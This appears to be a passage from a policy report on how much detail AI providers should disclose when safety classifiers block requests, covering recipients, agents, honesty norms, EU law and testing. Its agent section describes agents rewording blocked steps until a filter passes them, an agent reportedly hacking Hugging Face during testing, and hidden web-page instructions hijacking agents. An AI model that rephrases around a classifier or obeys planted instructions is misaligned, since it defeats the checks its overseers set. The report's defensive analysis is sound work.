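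Nobody knows these numbers to within a factor of four, so we can't use the formula to decide the biology case. The result depends heavily on whether an attacker could infer the category anyway. A provider might also reasonably refuse to accept even a small chance of many deaths to save researchers' time, however much time it would save. But the 50,000 false blocks would remain, and the provider would owe those researchers a support team that answers quickly.

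The provider should make the comparison separately for each detail. An exact score fails the comparison for both filters. None of the usual fixes requires one, so showing it would save honest developers nothing. If showing the score added 1 in 100 to a biology attacker's chance of success, the expected harm would be $20 million a year.

### Four recipients

| Recipient | Customer-service filter | Biology classifier |
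|---|---|---|
| Anonymous end user | 1, with a way to reach a person | 1 |
| Ordinary developer | 3, or 4 if the developer sets the filter's level | 2, or 3 if an attacker could infer the category |
| Verified organisation | 4 | 3, with further details from support |
| Software agent | 2, with the category in the developer's log | 2, with the category in the log if the developer may see it |

An anonymous end user can't adjust a filter or edit a system prompt, so naming the category rarely helps them. The shop's filter is a partial exception, because a customer who has sworn at the chatbot about a late parcel can act on "Please rephrase this without the insults", which gives the category in plain words. The message should describe the text, not guess at the person's motives. Anthropic lists "unnecessarily assumes or cites potential bad intent" among the faults it doesn't want in Claude's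 answers.

A block for self-harm needs more than a generic message, whatever level of disclosure the provider has chosen. Anthropic tells Claude to always refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if it can't say anything else. If a classifier stops the conversation before Claude can answer, Claude can't do this, so the app has to include that information in the block message.

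An ordinary developer should normally get the category, since most repairs depend on it. For biology, rung 3 is justified if the records of banned accounts show that those attackers could nearly always have predicted the label. Anthropic already returns `bio` to ordinary developers, even though it measures few false positives in that category. The procedure in this report is slightly stricter than that, because fewer false positives mean less benefit to weigh against the risk.

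Verifying a customer lets a provider disclose more, and often also changes what the customer may do. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects OpenAI's announcements, lists a life sciences model from autumn 2026, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, that is open only to organisations and users OpenAI has approved for it. Approval for the company's separate Discovery programme isn't enough. Permission to do the work may matter more to these customers than a better explanation of why a filter stopped it.

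The other example is a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI gives the classifier's scores to approved organisations so that trained reviewers can decide which images to examine first. This is rung 5 in one of the most sensitive categories. However, the classifier doesn't block these organisations' requests, and the reviewers need the scores to do their job. The example supports giving scores to vetted people who need them, but it doesn't support adding a score to every block that a verified company receives.

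### Agents that rephrase and retry

Deciding how much to show an agent is harder because it is software that can act on an explanation. Suppose an agent is testing a company's website for weaknesses and gets the reply "Blocked: cyber". A person might stop to check whether the company had authorised the test, but the agent may reword the same step to sound more innocent and send it again.

The provider sees the same pattern of requests it would see if someone had set out to probe the filter, even though nobody has. A request that the classifier was right to block may also get through. If each rewording had a 20% chance of passing (an invented figure), independently of the others, an agent that tried five would succeed 67% of the time. The problem is plausible. An OpenAI agent hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during testing, which, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center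 of updated AI model guidelines*, highlighted how models can bypass safeguards while pursuing a goal.

An agent is less likely to mistake a block for an answer and carry on if the service sends it an error instead of an ordinary reply. Redpanda's gateway shows people the filter's message as an ordinary reply, but it sends agents an HTTP 403 error with the code `guardrail_intervened`, and the software running the agent records that step as failed.

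If the filter acts after the model has begun streaming its answer, Redpanda can no longer turn the reply into an error, so the agent receives the message as normal text. Developers who rely on the error code should also check for the message itself.

The reply to an agent should contain a fixed instruction, such as stop, use another model or ask a person. The category should go in the developer's log, where a person can decide whether to change the prompt. For `reasoning_extraction`, Anthropic advises developers to contact support with the request ID if a reworded prompt also fails, which works well here. An honest developer who follows this advice sends a handful of requests, while an agent left to experiment might send hundreds.

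Withholding the category from an agent is only a partial defence, because the agent can guess the subject as easily as a human attacker can, so the developer also needs to limit retries. OWASP recommends limiting each agent's outside calls and steps, with tighter limits for agents that read untrusted content. It also recommends monitoring for any agent or session with an unusual number of denials.

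An account's good record doesn't make its agent safe. Hidden instructions in a web page can take over a verified company's agent, and the agent will still pass every login check. As OWASP puts it, "Authentication confirms identity, not intent". So an agent should get the cautious reply even when its owner qualifies for more detail.

### Admitting a refusal without explaining it

Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, "even if it can't say why", so that they can look for help elsewhere. Developers can't override this requirement. Claude may withhold its reasons when that seems prudent, but it must not give a deliberately poor answer while implying that it is its best.

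Applied to classifier blocks, this standard would rule out rung 0 and allow rung 1. It doesn't settle whether to name the category.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on reasons, arguing in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does so that they can question unfair treatment. OpenAI makes this argument for publishing its rules, and a public list of blocked categories might satisfy it. But the French chatbot's developer could hardly have questioned a "sexual" label that he never saw, so the argument also gives some support for naming the category of each block.

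The rules themselves are less specific. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, tells models to follow instructions except in certain categories that require a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as is safe. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added a section to the spec in August called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". In October it reorganised the spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a review by thezvi, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

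Both companies wrote these documents for models, and a classifier block comes from outside the model, so neither document commits its company to a particular error message. Still, a company that tells its model to admit when it isn't helping would be inconsistent if it hid its own filters' blocks.

### Rounding or hiding confidence values

OWASP's advice to round or remove confidence values applies most directly to rungs 4 and 5. The chemistry teacher's three versions of a question scored 0.62, 0.61 and 0.75, which round to 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. Rounding hides the second version's small improvement but not the third's much worse score.

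OWASP makes an exception where people need the confidence value to do their work, as doctors may when software helps with a diagnosis. Even then, it recommends reducing detail, for example by rounding or adding random noise. A service that adds noise should always add the same noise to the same text. Otherwise an attacker can send the text repeatedly and average the noise away, as attackers did to measure small differences in timing.

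Hiding scores doesn't make a classifier better at recognising harmful requests. OWASP compares this to gradient masking, a defence that hides the information an attacker would use to improve an attack but leaves the weakness in place, and warns that it is fragile on its own. The provider should keep the scores in its own records, so that it can watch for signs of an attack while the sender sees only the blocks. OWASP notes that an attack in progress often shows up as a series of slightly altered inputs with generally rising confidence values. For a safety classifier, the equivalent might be a run of similar prompts whose harm scores fall towards the threshold.

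### When European law requires reasons

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) requires hosting services, which store information that users provide, to explain restrictions they impose because a user's content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The requirement covers removing or demoting content, stopping payments, suspending all or part of the service, and closing an account.

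The service must give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". It must describe the restriction and the facts behind it, disclose any use of automated means, identify the law or contract term it relied on, explain why the content breached that law or term, and tell the user how to challenge the decision. This is at least rung 3 on the ladder, but the service doesn't have to provide a score.

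A service need not send a statement in three main cases: it has no electronic contact details for the user, the content is deceptive, high-volume commercial material such as spam, or it acted on an order from a public authority. The article has no exception for security, so a provider that wanted to withhold a category to hinder attackers would have to rely on the requirement that reasons be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances".

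It is doubtful that Article 17 covers blocked prompts. A chat service that stores a user's conversations somewhat resembles a hosting service, but an API that deletes each prompt after answering it resembles one much less. Blocking a prompt also doesn't remove anything the user provided, since the text stays on the user's screen and the missing answer would have come from the model. Someone could argue that a refusal suspends part of the service, but the article fits that situation awkwardly.

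The article fits account closures much better, since it lists them explicitly. A provider with European customers therefore has a weaker legal case for a vague suspension notice than for a vague block message. Its lawyers should check both kinds of notice, and the answer may differ between its chat app and its API.

### Tests before and after a change

A provider can test whether naming categories helps by showing the label to a random half of developer accounts and comparing the two halves over the same period. Comparing the months before and after the change is simpler but less reliable, because providers often update their models and classifiers, and those updates may have caused the difference. The provider should assign whole accounts rather than single requests, because a developer who sees the label once will remember it the next time.

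**Time to resolve wrong blocks** runs from the first wrong block until the same task gets an answer. The count has to include developers who give up. If 60 of 100 developers fix the problem within a day and the other 40 leave, the average for the 60 looks excellent. The share of all 100 who fixed the problem within a week is less misleading. Staff will have to review a sample of blocks to establish which were wrong.

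To measure the share of tickets with an identifiable cause, staff read each complaint and record whether its details are enough to identify the cause, such as a particular category, an account restriction or an outage. This share can mislead if the label works well, because developers will fix the easy cases without writing in. Suppose there were 1,000 tickets before the change, 400 of them with an identifiable cause. Afterwards, developers solve 300 of those 400 themselves, and the label identifies the cause in 200 of the 600 previously unexplained tickets. The share rises only from 40% to 43%, but the number of unexplained tickets falls from 600 to 400. The provider should report both the share and the number of unexplained tickets.

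**Red-team success at a fixed query budget.** A red team attacks the system with its owner's permission, and only half of the testers see the category. Each tester's query budget should match the number of requests a real attacker could send before reaching the provider's account limits. OWASP roughly estimates that some attacks need dozens or hundreds of inputs and others need thousands, which is a reason to try more than one budget.

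The number of trials depends on how small a difference matters. If p is the success rate without the label and d is the difference to detect, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

trials for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed without the label. For the customer-service filter, naming the category stops being worthwhile when it adds 7.3 percentage points, and detecting that takes about 265 trials per group. A shop could run that many with automated attackers, and it can decide in advance to remove the label if the difference is too large.

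For the biology classifier, the break-even difference is 1 in 4,000, or 0.025 percentage points, and the test would need about 23 million trials per group. A smaller test could still show that the label helps attackers a lot, which would be a good reason to remove it. But if a few hundred testers found no difference, the provider would know only that the effect wasn't large, and in biology even a very small effect could matter.
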